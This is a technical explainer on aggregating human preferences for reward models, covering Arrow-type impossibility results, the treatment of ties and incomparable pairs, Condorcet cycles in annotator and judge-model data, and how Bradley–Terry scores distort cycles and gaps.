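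The example of the three annotators shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose any two of them who agree on a pair can always settle how the group ranks it. Annotators 1 and 3 put A above B, and annotators 1 and 2 put B above C, so a transitive group ranking must put A above C. But only annotator 1 ranks A above C, so under independence annotator 1 can settle that pair alone. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) proves the theorem by generalizing this step: if two groups can each settle a pair, so can the people who belong to both. Completeness also requires one side to prevail whenever people split over a pair, so any group of two or more that can settle a pair contains a smaller group that can too. Repeating the argument eventually leaves one person, the dictator.

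The Borda count is a well-known rule that violates independence. With three options, it awards two points for each first place and one for each second place. (A fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count if annotators compare every pair equally often.) In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. If those three people move green above red, blue still has 6 points, but red falls to 4 and green rises to 5, so blue wins. The group's order of red and blue has reversed even though nobody changed their mind about those two colours.

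### Group rankings with gaps

The group could also leave some pairs unranked. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* argues that a group shouldn't be expected to produce a complete order, because its members will almost certainly disagree. The most cautious rule ranks one answer above another only if everyone does. Suppose three annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. All three put A above C but disagree about how B compares with each, so the group ranks A above C and leaves B unranked against both.

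The unanimity ranking, or Pareto ranking, puts one output above another only when everyone does. It is transitive if each person's ranking is, because if everyone puts A above B and B above C, everyone also puts A above C. Pairs it leaves unranked can't all be treated as ties. People may disagree about A and B, and about B and C, but all put A above C. If the two unranked pairs were ties, A would have to equal C, which everyone denies.

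The rule also works when annotators' own rankings are incomplete, but it leaves many pairs unranked. It ranks none of the three pairs in the Condorcet example. If a single annotator finds A and B incomparable, the rule leaves that pair unranked, even if 99 others prefer A. Larger panels make this worse. If each annotator has a 95% chance of preferring A, independently of the others, a panel of three will unanimously prefer A 86% of the time, and a panel of twenty only 36% of the time.

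Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009) showed in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* that Arrow's theorem, in its original form, does not hold when both the annotators and the group can leave pairs unranked, because the unanimity rule satisfies independence and has no dictator. But under this rule every annotator is what they call a weak dictator, a person whose preferences the group never reverses. If one annotator prefers A to B, the group can leave the pair unranked but cannot rank B above A.

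They then proved that a version of Arrow's theorem again holds if the group's order must rank all the answers that nothing beats as equally good, or all the answers that beat nothing as equally good. With at least two people and three options, any rule that always returns such an order and satisfies unanimity and independence must have a weak dictator. This result still applies if a developer lets the group leave pairs in the middle of the ranking undecided but always wants a best answer or several equally good ones.

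Endriss and Grandi drop that requirement and add the condition that the group never makes a comparison that none of its members makes. They show that the only rules left are oligarchies, in which the group makes a comparison exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup does. The subgroup can be everyone, which gives the unanimity rule, or one person, which gives a dictatorship. If everyone's ranking and the group's must also have a settled end, only dictatorships remain. Leaving pairs unranked therefore avoids a single dictator, but a developer who insists on independence has to choose between giving many people a veto and ignoring some of them.

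### Counting ties, gaps and missing votes

Rules that count votes need a way to treat annotators who prefer neither answer. If four people prefer A, three prefer B and three find the answers incomparable, an ordinary majority rule leaves out the last three and puts A above B. The majority rule that Pini and colleagues use puts A above B only if the people who prefer A outnumber the other two groups combined. Here four people prefer A and the other groups total six, so the pair stays unranked.

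In a Borda-type rule, the treatment can change which answer wins. Write each answer's score as the average share of votes it gets against the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, count a tie as half a win for each answer. Other rules could leave the vote out, or count it but give neither answer any credit. Suppose ten annotators judge three answers:

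- Three rank them A, B, C.
- One ranks them B, A, C.
- Four put B above both A and C, but don't choose between A and C.
- Two put both A and C above B, but don't choose between A and C.

The vote between outputs A and B is split five to five, and B beats C by eight to two. Four people prefer A to C, nobody prefers C to A, and six don't choose.

| Treatment of the six votes on A and C | A's score | B's score | C's score | Winner |
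|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each answer | 60% | 65% | 25% | B |
| Leave them out | 75% | 65% | 10% | A |
| Count them, with no credit | 45% | 65% | 10% | B |

The order also changes in a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes. B scores about 0.15 higher than A if the six votes count as half-wins, but A scores about 0.2 higher than B if they are left out. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" responses as half-wins and left out comparisons that people were unable to make, so under their scheme the winner would depend on which of these responses the six annotators gave.

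When four of ten people choose between A and C and six don't, how to count the six depends on why they didn't choose. If they think A and C are equally good, counting each of them as half a win for A and half a win for C records their view fairly. If they find the two incomparable, neither leaving them out nor counting half-wins is neutral. Leaving them out treats the choices of the other four as the view of all ten, and counting half-wins treats the six as if they had judged A and C equally good.

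Alternatively, the six annotators may not have seen the pair. In *Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues separate such missing judgments from incomparability. They ask which options could still win once the missing judgments are known, and which will win whatever those judgments are. With the Borda-type scores above, A would win if at least five of the six preferred it to C, B would win if at most three did, and C couldn't win. The developer could settle the matter by collecting six more votes, but this would not help if the annotators had already seen the pair and found it incomparable.

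### Cycles as the number of answers grows

A language model can write any number of answers to a prompt, which gives majorities more chances to form a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study how likely such cycles are. They require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever of two answers a majority prefers. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the scores to predict the size of the majority.

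If no vote is evenly split, answers can be given scores that agree with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. No scores can fit a cycle, but without one, some answer beats all the others and can have the highest score. The answer that beats all the remaining ones can have the next highest score, and so on until every answer has a score.

If every pair of answers has a winner, any cycle of more than three answers contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Checking every set of three answers is therefore enough to tell whether there are any cycles.

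For three answers, Liu, Long and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixtures of the six strict rankings produce a cycle. They then let the number of answers n grow, with at least three annotators who each draw a strict ranking at random. The chance of at least one cycle satisfies

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance that there is no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially.

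The simplest case shows where the exponential comes from. If three annotators each pick one of the six rankings of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations form a cycle, or about 5.6%. A longer list of answers can be divided into separate groups of three. Each group has the same chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none does is (17/18) raised to the number of groups. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 15% with 9 answers, 43% with 30, and 99% with 300. The true figures are higher because cycles can also combine answers from different groups.

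A majority winner, an answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote, also becomes unlikely. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that for m annotators, where m is at least three, its probability falls roughly as

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three annotators this is 1/√n, so having four times as many answers halves the chance of a majority winner. With an even number of annotators it is about 1/n. The result still holds if some annotators choose their rankings in any way at all, provided that more than half of the panel draws them at random.

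### How much the random rankings matter

Both results cover annotators who are equally likely to give any ranking, and a more general case called the Luce model. In this model each answer has a positive weight. An annotator picks the top answer with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks the second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits as the number of answers grows.

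When a majority of three annotators decides each comparison, even a much better answer can lose to some of its rivals. Suppose one answer has a weight of 9 and every other answer has a weight of 1, so each annotator prefers the first answer to any given rival 90% of the time. At least two of the three annotators will still prefer a given rival 2.8% of the time, so the first answer will lose to about three of 100 rivals on average.

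These upsets come from asking only three people. In the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks A above B is

$$P(A \text{ above } B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B}$$

where λ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. Across the whole population, the answer with the higher weight therefore wins every majority vote, and no cycle is possible. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove this for any model in which each option has a single worth and people perceive it with independent noise that follows the same distribution for every option. If all the weights are equal, the population is evenly split on every pair, and any majority on a panel is an accident.

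The theorem therefore shows that scores often cannot reproduce all the majority verdicts of a small panel. It doesn't show that the population's preferences contain cycles, because the proof starts from the assumption that they don't. Liu, Long and colleagues conclude more broadly that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. That conclusion needs evidence of cycles that persist in large groups, like the one among the accuracy, clarity and warmth voters.

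The theorem is about the number of answers, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to describe cycles as becoming almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, a large enough pool makes a cycle very unlikely.

The assumption of strict rankings also becomes less realistic as the number of answers grows. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few main types, with many paraphrases of each. An annotator might call two paraphrases equal, but the theorem requires a strict preference. If a thousand answers are paraphrases of five, and annotators tie the paraphrases, the number of answers that can form a cycle is closer to five than to a thousand. Liu, Long and colleagues argue that a more precise comparison can always resolve a tie. This may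 work for small differences in quality, but the frank and gentle answers to the grieving owner can remain incomparable however carefully the annotator reads them.

Liu, Long and colleagues checked the predicted rate for majority winners by simulating three to six annotators and 100 to 400 answers. All the answers had the same weight except one, whose weight was at most 1.65 times as high, so an annotator would prefer it to any other answer no more than 62% of the time. The simulations matched the theory, but they are weak evidence about prompts for which some answers are plainly wrong. The researchers acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few answers in practice. But a reward model has to score answers that nobody compared, so the limit of many answers still has some relevance.

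### When majorities form an order

Cycles are rarer when annotators share a standard of quality. If three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and three annotators draw their rankings from the corresponding Luce model, their majority votes form a cycle about 1.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% when all rankings are equally likely. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers usually assume such a standard and treat disagreement as noise. That assumption is more plausible for a question with a correct answer than for one where people disagree because of their values or cultures.

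The noise must also be similar for every answer. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with four unusual dice:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Four dice can be numbered so that A rolls higher than B two-thirds of the time, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A equally often. Suppose each die is an answer and each roll is one annotator's opinion of it. Every annotator then has a transitive ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Everyone finds answer B acceptable, while D divides people sharply. Majority preferences can therefore form a cycle when some answers are much more divisive than others, even if each annotator's opinions of the four answers are independent.

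Annotators can also disagree in a way that prevents cycles. Suppose three answers differ only in length, and each annotator has a favourite length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Nobody then ranks the medium answer last, so if a majority prefers the short answer to the medium one, everyone in that majority must rank them short, medium, long. The same majority prefers short to long, so there cannot be a cycle in which short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short. The same reasoning rules out a cycle in the other direction.

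The economist Amartya Sen identified a more general condition called value restriction. It requires that any three answers include one that no annotator ranks first among the three, one that no annotator ranks second, or one that no annotator ranks last. When this condition holds, majority voting is transitive if the number of annotators is odd and their rankings have no ties. Condorcet's example violates the condition because A, B and C each come first once, second once and last once.

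Pini and colleagues extend Sen's theorem to rankings with gaps, provided that its condition holds however one fills the gaps. This is demanding. If an annotator prefers the short answer to the long one but cannot place the medium one, filling the gap might put the medium answer last, which single-peaked preferences rule out. Pini and colleagues suggest the result is most useful when annotators leave few gaps and have similar rankings. Answers that differ in accuracy, clarity and warmth may not fit on any single line.

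There can be a majority winner even when other answers form a cycle. In the theorem on growing numbers of answers, a single cycle anywhere counts, and 300 answers contain about 4.5 million groups of three. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which answers 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but answer 4 beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. No scores can represent all these majorities, yet answer 4 is the majority winner. It also has the highest average share of the votes, so the Borda count picks it too.

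If no vote between two answers is evenly split, the answers always fall into levels. Each level contains either a single answer or a cycle, and every answer in a higher level beats every answer in a lower one. If three muddled medical answers form a cycle in the lowest level, a system that only has to give the best answer can ignore their order. The order may still affect training, because a reward model also has to guide a language model that mostly writes poor answers. A cycle in the top level is more serious, because a majority would prefer another answer to whichever one the system gives. Nash-based training responds to such a cycle by producing a system that picks at random among several answers.

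## How often judgments of AI outputs form cycles

If cycles are rare, a single score loses little even though it cannot represent them. It is hard to say how rare they are because studies count cycles differently and careless choices also produce them.

### Counting circular triads

The smallest possible cycle involves three answers, and statisticians call it a circular triad. Suppose an annotator compares four answers and picks a winner in every pair:

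- A beats B and C.
- B beats C and D.
- C beats D.
- D beats A.

There are four ways to choose three of these answers. A, B and C form an order, and so do B, C and D. But A, B and D form a circular triad, because A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. A, C and D form another circular triad.

With more answers, it is quicker to count wins. When three answers form an order, exactly one of them beats the other two. In a circular triad, none does. An answer with s wins therefore comes top in s(s − 1)/2 triads. Subtracting these from the total number of triads leaves the circular ones:

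$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

In the example, A and B have two wins each and C and D have one, so T = 4 − 2 = 2.

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence compares T with the largest number of circular triads that n answers allow:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

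A coefficient of 1 means no cycles. Four answers allow at most two circular triads, and the annotator above has two, so the coefficient is 0, the worst possible value. If the annotator had picked A over D, the answers would form the order A, B, C, D and the coefficient would be 1. If the annotator had instead departed from that order by picking B over A, the coefficient would still be 1, because the answers would form the order B, A, C, D.

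Someone who flips a coin for every pair makes a quarter of all triads circular on average. Their coefficient averages 0.5 with four answers but only 0.09 with thirty, so coefficients from sets of different sizes are not comparable. The share of circular triads avoids this problem. Some researchers report the share of prompts with any cycle among their answers, which gives higher figures. With four answers per prompt, coin flips produce at least one cycle 62.5% of the time.

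### Cycles from noise alone

An annotator with a perfectly transitive ranking will still produce cycles by making mistakes. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, worked out how many to expect from a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores. The chance of an upset shrinks exponentially with the gap between two answers, so nearly all circular triads involve close neighbours. The number of such groups grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the total number of triads grows with its cube. If each answer beats the next one down 73% of the time, the formula gives these figures:

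| Answers | Triads | Expected circular triads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 13% |
| 10 | 120 | 2.7 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 161,700 | 39 | 0.02% |

The share falls because each new answer extends the range of quality. If 100 answers instead had scores spread evenly between 0 and 2, the same range as the first three, about 20% of their triads would be circular. When one language model writes many answers to one prompt, they are probably closer to this case.

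How often human annotators produce cycles depends more on their error rate than on the number of answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every reversal came from a random mistake, as in Birnbaum's true-and-error model, this implies an error rate of 20% per judgment. Someone with transitive preferences and this error rate would produce a cycle in 16% of triads.

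That estimate is rough because the sample is small and some people may have changed their minds or moved to "about the same" rather than made a mistake. Still, a cycle rate of 10% or 15% among human annotators would not by itself be evidence that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

### Splitting margins into scores and a cycle

Counting triads treats a narrow win the same as a large one. The Hodge decomposition, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) applies to rankings, uses the size of each win. It splits a table of margins into a part that differences between the items' scores can explain and a part that consists of cycles.

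Suppose 100 annotators compare each pair of three answers. Of these, 65 prefer A to B, 62 prefer B to C, and 53 prefer C to A. The margins, votes for minus votes against, are 30, 24 and 6, which add up to 60 around the circle. Differences between scores always cancel out around a circle, so the whole 60 must belong to the cyclic part, which divides it equally among the three pairs. Scores account for the rest:

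| Pair | Margin | Part from scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B over C | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| C over A | 6 | −14 | 20 |

Scores of 8 for A, −2 for B and −6 for C produce the third column. These scores are the least-squares fit to the margins, which is one of several equivalent definitions in *The Network HHD* (2020). The sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the margins (312 + 1,200 = 1,512), so the cyclic part accounts for 79% of the total.

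*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that a table can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. If 53 people had preferred A to C instead, the majorities would form the order A, B, C, but the cyclic part would still be 16 per pair because A's lead over C would be much smaller than the other two margins imply. The cyclic part also depends on the scale. Percentages that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly have a small cyclic part when expressed as vote margins, but none when converted to log odds, the scale on which the model's scores add up.

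With more answers, the cyclic part can include circular triads and longer loops around pairs that nobody compared. If most of the cyclic part comes from triads, the order of closely ranked answers is unreliable, but readers can still trust the order of answers ranked far apart.

### The missing human figures

No published study appears to report how often one annotator's choices among three AI answers form a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Most published cycle rates for AI answers come from judge models.

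Large datasets do not show how often human judgments form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but reports cycle rates only for judge models. Most of its data come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where it counts a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher score. Preferences inferred this way cannot form a cycle, because each comment has a single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs the cycles in its cyclic dataset, for example by comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness.

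Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposed checking each annotator's consistency by counting transitive triads, which takes less time than repeating the whole task. The method allows ties. An annotator who picks "better", "worse" or "equal" at random would produce a transitive triad 48% of the time (13 of 27 possible patterns), compared with 75% when ties are not allowed. Amidei did not test the method on annotators, and warned that it suits narrow questions such as grammaticality better than overall quality, where people may switch criteria between pairs.

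Votes from many people are only indirect evidence of cycles in any one person's judgments, because combining votes across prompts and people can create cycles that no single voter has, as in Condorcet's example. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analyses 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and finds a cycle among three models near the bottom of the ranking. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for cyclic patterns in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. Scores for the 32 models can account for only 31 independent differences among those 74 pairs, which leaves 43 dimensions for cycles. If random error were equally large for every pair, more than half of that error would look cyclic.

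### How often judge models produce cycles

Judge models are easier to study because researchers can ask them about every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the prompts from AlpacaEval, a test that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. For each prompt, they took answers from three models and had the judge compare all three pairs. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of triples violated transitivity, and the rate was highest when all three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of which models were compared, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

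Some of these cycles come from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle, even among three identical answers, if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Xu and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Compared with choosing the order at random, this reduced their measure of how intransitive the preferences were by 17% to 44% for the stronger judges. Some intransitivity remained, so position bias was not the only cause.

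Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models they compared when they averaged over all prompts. The ranking still changed with the baseline, for example when they used Llama-3-70B instead of Claude-3-Opus. This can happen without a cycle. If model X beats baseline A 60% of the time and baseline B 55% of the time, while model Y beats A 55% of the time and B 60%, then X ranks above Y against A and below Y against B. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the ranking's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 95.0% to 96.4%.

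Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, tested more recent judges on sets of four answers. The studies count different things:

| Study | Judge model | Counted as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Intransitive triple | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Intransitive triple | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cycle in a testable triple | 4.7% |
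| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | Cycle in a testable triple | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cycle in a testable triple | 15.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Intransitive triple, including some with ties | 0.3–2.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Intransitive triple, including some with ties | 2.3–23.4% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Any cycle among four answers | 5.0% |
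| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Any cycle among four answers | 8.2% |

Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If they left the other triples out of the total, a judge flipping coins would produce cycles in 50% of the counted triples rather than 25%. In the last two rows, if there are no ties, a set of four answers with a cycle contains one or two circular triads out of four, so GPT-5.2's 5.0% would mean that 1.3% to 2.5% of triads are circular.

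Wang and colleagues' violation rates depend heavily on how they derived a verdict from the judge's output. They asked each judge about a pair in both orders. When they combined the most likely verdict from each order, Llama's rate was 22% to 23%. When they instead averaged the judge's probabilities across the two orders before choosing a verdict, it fell to between 2% and 4%. Their count includes triples in which A beats B but C ties with both, so the higher figure partly reflects ties between close answers. The drop still suggests that many of the small model's violations come from weak preferences that a forced verdict exaggerates.

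Pokharel and colleagues had three small language models compare pairs of households in need of housing and pairs of emergency patients in need of care. The share of circular triads stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew, which they contrast with equally spaced Bradley–Terry scores, under which the share falls. But they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from the same data. A random triad from a random subset is a random triad from the full set, so the expected share would be the same at every subset size, whatever produced the cycles.

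Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the process with a new sample of pairs. Cycle rates are a poor measure of whether a judge's verdicts are repeatable, because a judge can avoid cycles by following one ranking consistently in each run, even if it makes up a new ranking for the next, and a judge whose verdicts form a cycle can give those same verdicts every time.

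### Removing cycles from the data

If cycles are mistakes, a developer can use them to find bad labels. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ELSPR* for data used to train judge models. For each prompt, they drew a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every pair. They then looked for groups of answers in which a chain of arrows leads from each answer to every other, which happens only when the answers lie on cycles. They removed the comparisons that caused the cycles and trained a judge on the rest. This judge's preferences were 13.8% less intransitive than those of a judge trained on all the data.

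Human annotators agreed with each other on 34.4% of the discarded comparisons and 52.6% of those that remained. The judge model agreed with the humans on 51.2% of the discarded comparisons and 80.6% of the rest. The filter clearly found hard or divisive comparisons, but low agreement does not mean they are errors. The earlier preprint of *ELSPR* (2025) describes two situations that lead to cycles. In one, the answers differ too little for the judge to notice. In the other, each answer has a different strength, such as rigour, vividness or richness. People would disagree in both situations, and the filter removes both kinds of comparison.

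Liu, Zhang and colleagues filter verdicts during reinforcement learning. A judge compares several new answers to a prompt, and an algorithm puts them in an order that contradicts as few verdicts as it can. The algorithm drops the verdicts that contradict this order, and each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. In the earlier four-answer example, the best order contradicts only D's win over A, which was D's only win. Dropping it changes the rewards from 1, 1, −1 and −1 to 2, 1, −1 and −2, so D falls from joint last to last.

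A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, compared with 52.0 for the same model trained with Elo ratings. Each score has an uncertainty of 1.1, so the difference could be due to chance. However, the method had the best average rank across seven measures. The researchers' argument that cycles reveal errors depends on their noise model, which assumes a single true ranking.

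*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges' graphs before removing cycles. Three small judges combined this way outperformed a single judge about ten times the size of each. But combining judges can create a Condorcet cycle, and to remove it, the algorithm drops a verdict that most of the judges support.

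### Error or competing qualities

Some cycles are too regular to be random errors. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven language models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the labels and the order of the items.

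They then tested whether one ranking with the same kind of random noise for every item could explain the choices. If it could, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain on nearly every task, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In most cases, a mixture of several rankings predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking.

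These rankings might reflect different values on moral questions, but some models also used several rankings for city populations, where only one order is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. This inconsistency is systematic but still a mistake. Repeating a comparison can therefore rule out random error without showing that competing qualities caused the cycle.

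Researchers can test whether a human annotator's preferences really form a cycle by having the same person repeat all three comparisons in one session and measuring how often a cycle reappears. Suppose each choice has a 20% chance of error. A cycle from the first round should then reappear in the second about 11% of the time if the person's ranking is transitive, and about half the time if their preferences really form a cycle. The experiment should also offer a tie option and vary the order of the answers.

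The researchers would then need to find out why a cycle persists. If competing qualities cause it, the annotator's separate judgments of accuracy, clarity and warmth should predict which way it runs, and the cycle should disappear when the researchers ask the annotator to judge only accuracy. If the annotator keeps overlooking the same factual error, pointing it out should break the cycle.

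## What a single score does to ties, gaps and cycles

A reward model trained on human preferences gives each answer one score, even when people judge answers to be tied, cannot compare them, or have preferences that really form a cycle. When no set of scores can match all the comparisons, the scores depend on how the Bradley–Terry model balances the conflicting ones.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, show that each result changes the scores in proportion to the outcome minus the prediction. If the model gives A a 70% chance of beating B and A wins, A's score rises in proportion to 0.3 and B's falls by the same amount. If A loses, its score falls in proportion to 0.7. At the best fit, these changes cancel out for every answer i:

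$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here n is the number of times annotators compared answers i and j, and p is the share of those comparisons that i won. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for answer i, and the right side is its actual number of wins. The scores only have to match each answer's total wins, so the model's prediction can be wrong for every pair.

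### A cycle that looks like a tie

Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the equations are

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = 1$$
$$\sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B - r_C) = \tfrac13 + \tfrac23 = 1$$
$$\sigma(r_C - r_A) + \sigma(r_C - r_B) = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = 1$$

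If the scores differed, the highest-scoring answer would have one prediction above 1/2 and another of at least 1/2, which add up to more than 1. All three scores must therefore be equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair.

Three equally good answers would get the same scores as the three in the cycle. It doesn't matter which of the equally good answers a system gives, but in the cycle, two-thirds of people would prefer a different answer, whichever one they get. The average loss is also the same in both cases, at 0.693, although a model that could represent the cycle would reach 0.637.

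A larger reward model can't close this gap, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* explains using log odds. Each two-thirds majority requires a score difference of log 2, so the differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The paper also splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from answers that the model's internal representation cannot distinguish, and the other from preferences that no score can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals more cycles.

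In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, a medium-sized representation often had the lowest total loss. Limited data or imperfect training probably explains why richer representations often did worse. With unlimited data and perfect training, a richer representation could not increase the total loss, because a reward model can always ignore the extra distinctions.

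### A missing pair decides the winner

Now suppose that nobody compares C with A. The two remaining pairs no longer form a circle, so the scores can fit both exactly:

$$r_A - r_B = \log 2, \qquad r_B - r_C = \log 2, \qquad r_A - r_C = \log 4$$

The model ranks A first and predicts that A beats C σ(log 4) = 4/5 of the time. In fact, people choose C two-thirds of the time. Leaving out a different pair produces a different winner:

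| Pair left out | Fitted order | Prediction for that pair | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | A, B, C | A wins 80% | C wins 67% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B wins 80% | A wins 67% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C wins 80% | B wins 67% |

The loss is now 0.637, the lowest possible for these votes. The reward model would pass a test on new comparisons of the same two pairs, so the developer would need votes on the missing pair to find the error.

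Comparing one pair less often than the others can also skew the scores. If annotators compare C with A half as often as they compare the other pairs, A scores about 0.17 above B, and B about 0.17 above C. The model then predicts that A beats C 58% of the time.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this. When no scores fit the preferences exactly, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. They also tested this on artificial preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and on an altered version that no scores fitted exactly but that had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the best-fitting ones in both cases. The predicted probabilities were wrong by an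 average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 points for the altered ones.

### An order among answers that people cannot rank

Incomparability leads to a different error. Let A be the frank answer to the grieving dog owner, B the gentle one, and A+ the frank answer with a clumsy sentence rewritten. Annotators who can't rank A and B split evenly when forced to choose. They prefer A+ to A 90% of the time, but still split evenly between A+ and B.

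If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the equations are

$$\sigma(r_{A+} - r_A) + \sigma(r_{A+} - r_B) = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$$
$$\sigma(r_B - r_{A+}) + \sigma(r_B - r_A) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$$
$$\sigma(r_A - r_{A+}) + \sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$$

By symmetry, B lies halfway between the other two. If d is the distance from B to either of them, the first equation becomes σ(2d) + σ(d) = 1.4, so d is about 0.58.

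| Pair | Annotators' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The model ranks the answers A+, B, A, although annotators had a preference in only one of the three pairs. It also understates that preference. The gap between A+ and A would be log 9, or 2.20, if the model were fitted to that pair alone, but including B reduces it to 1.15.

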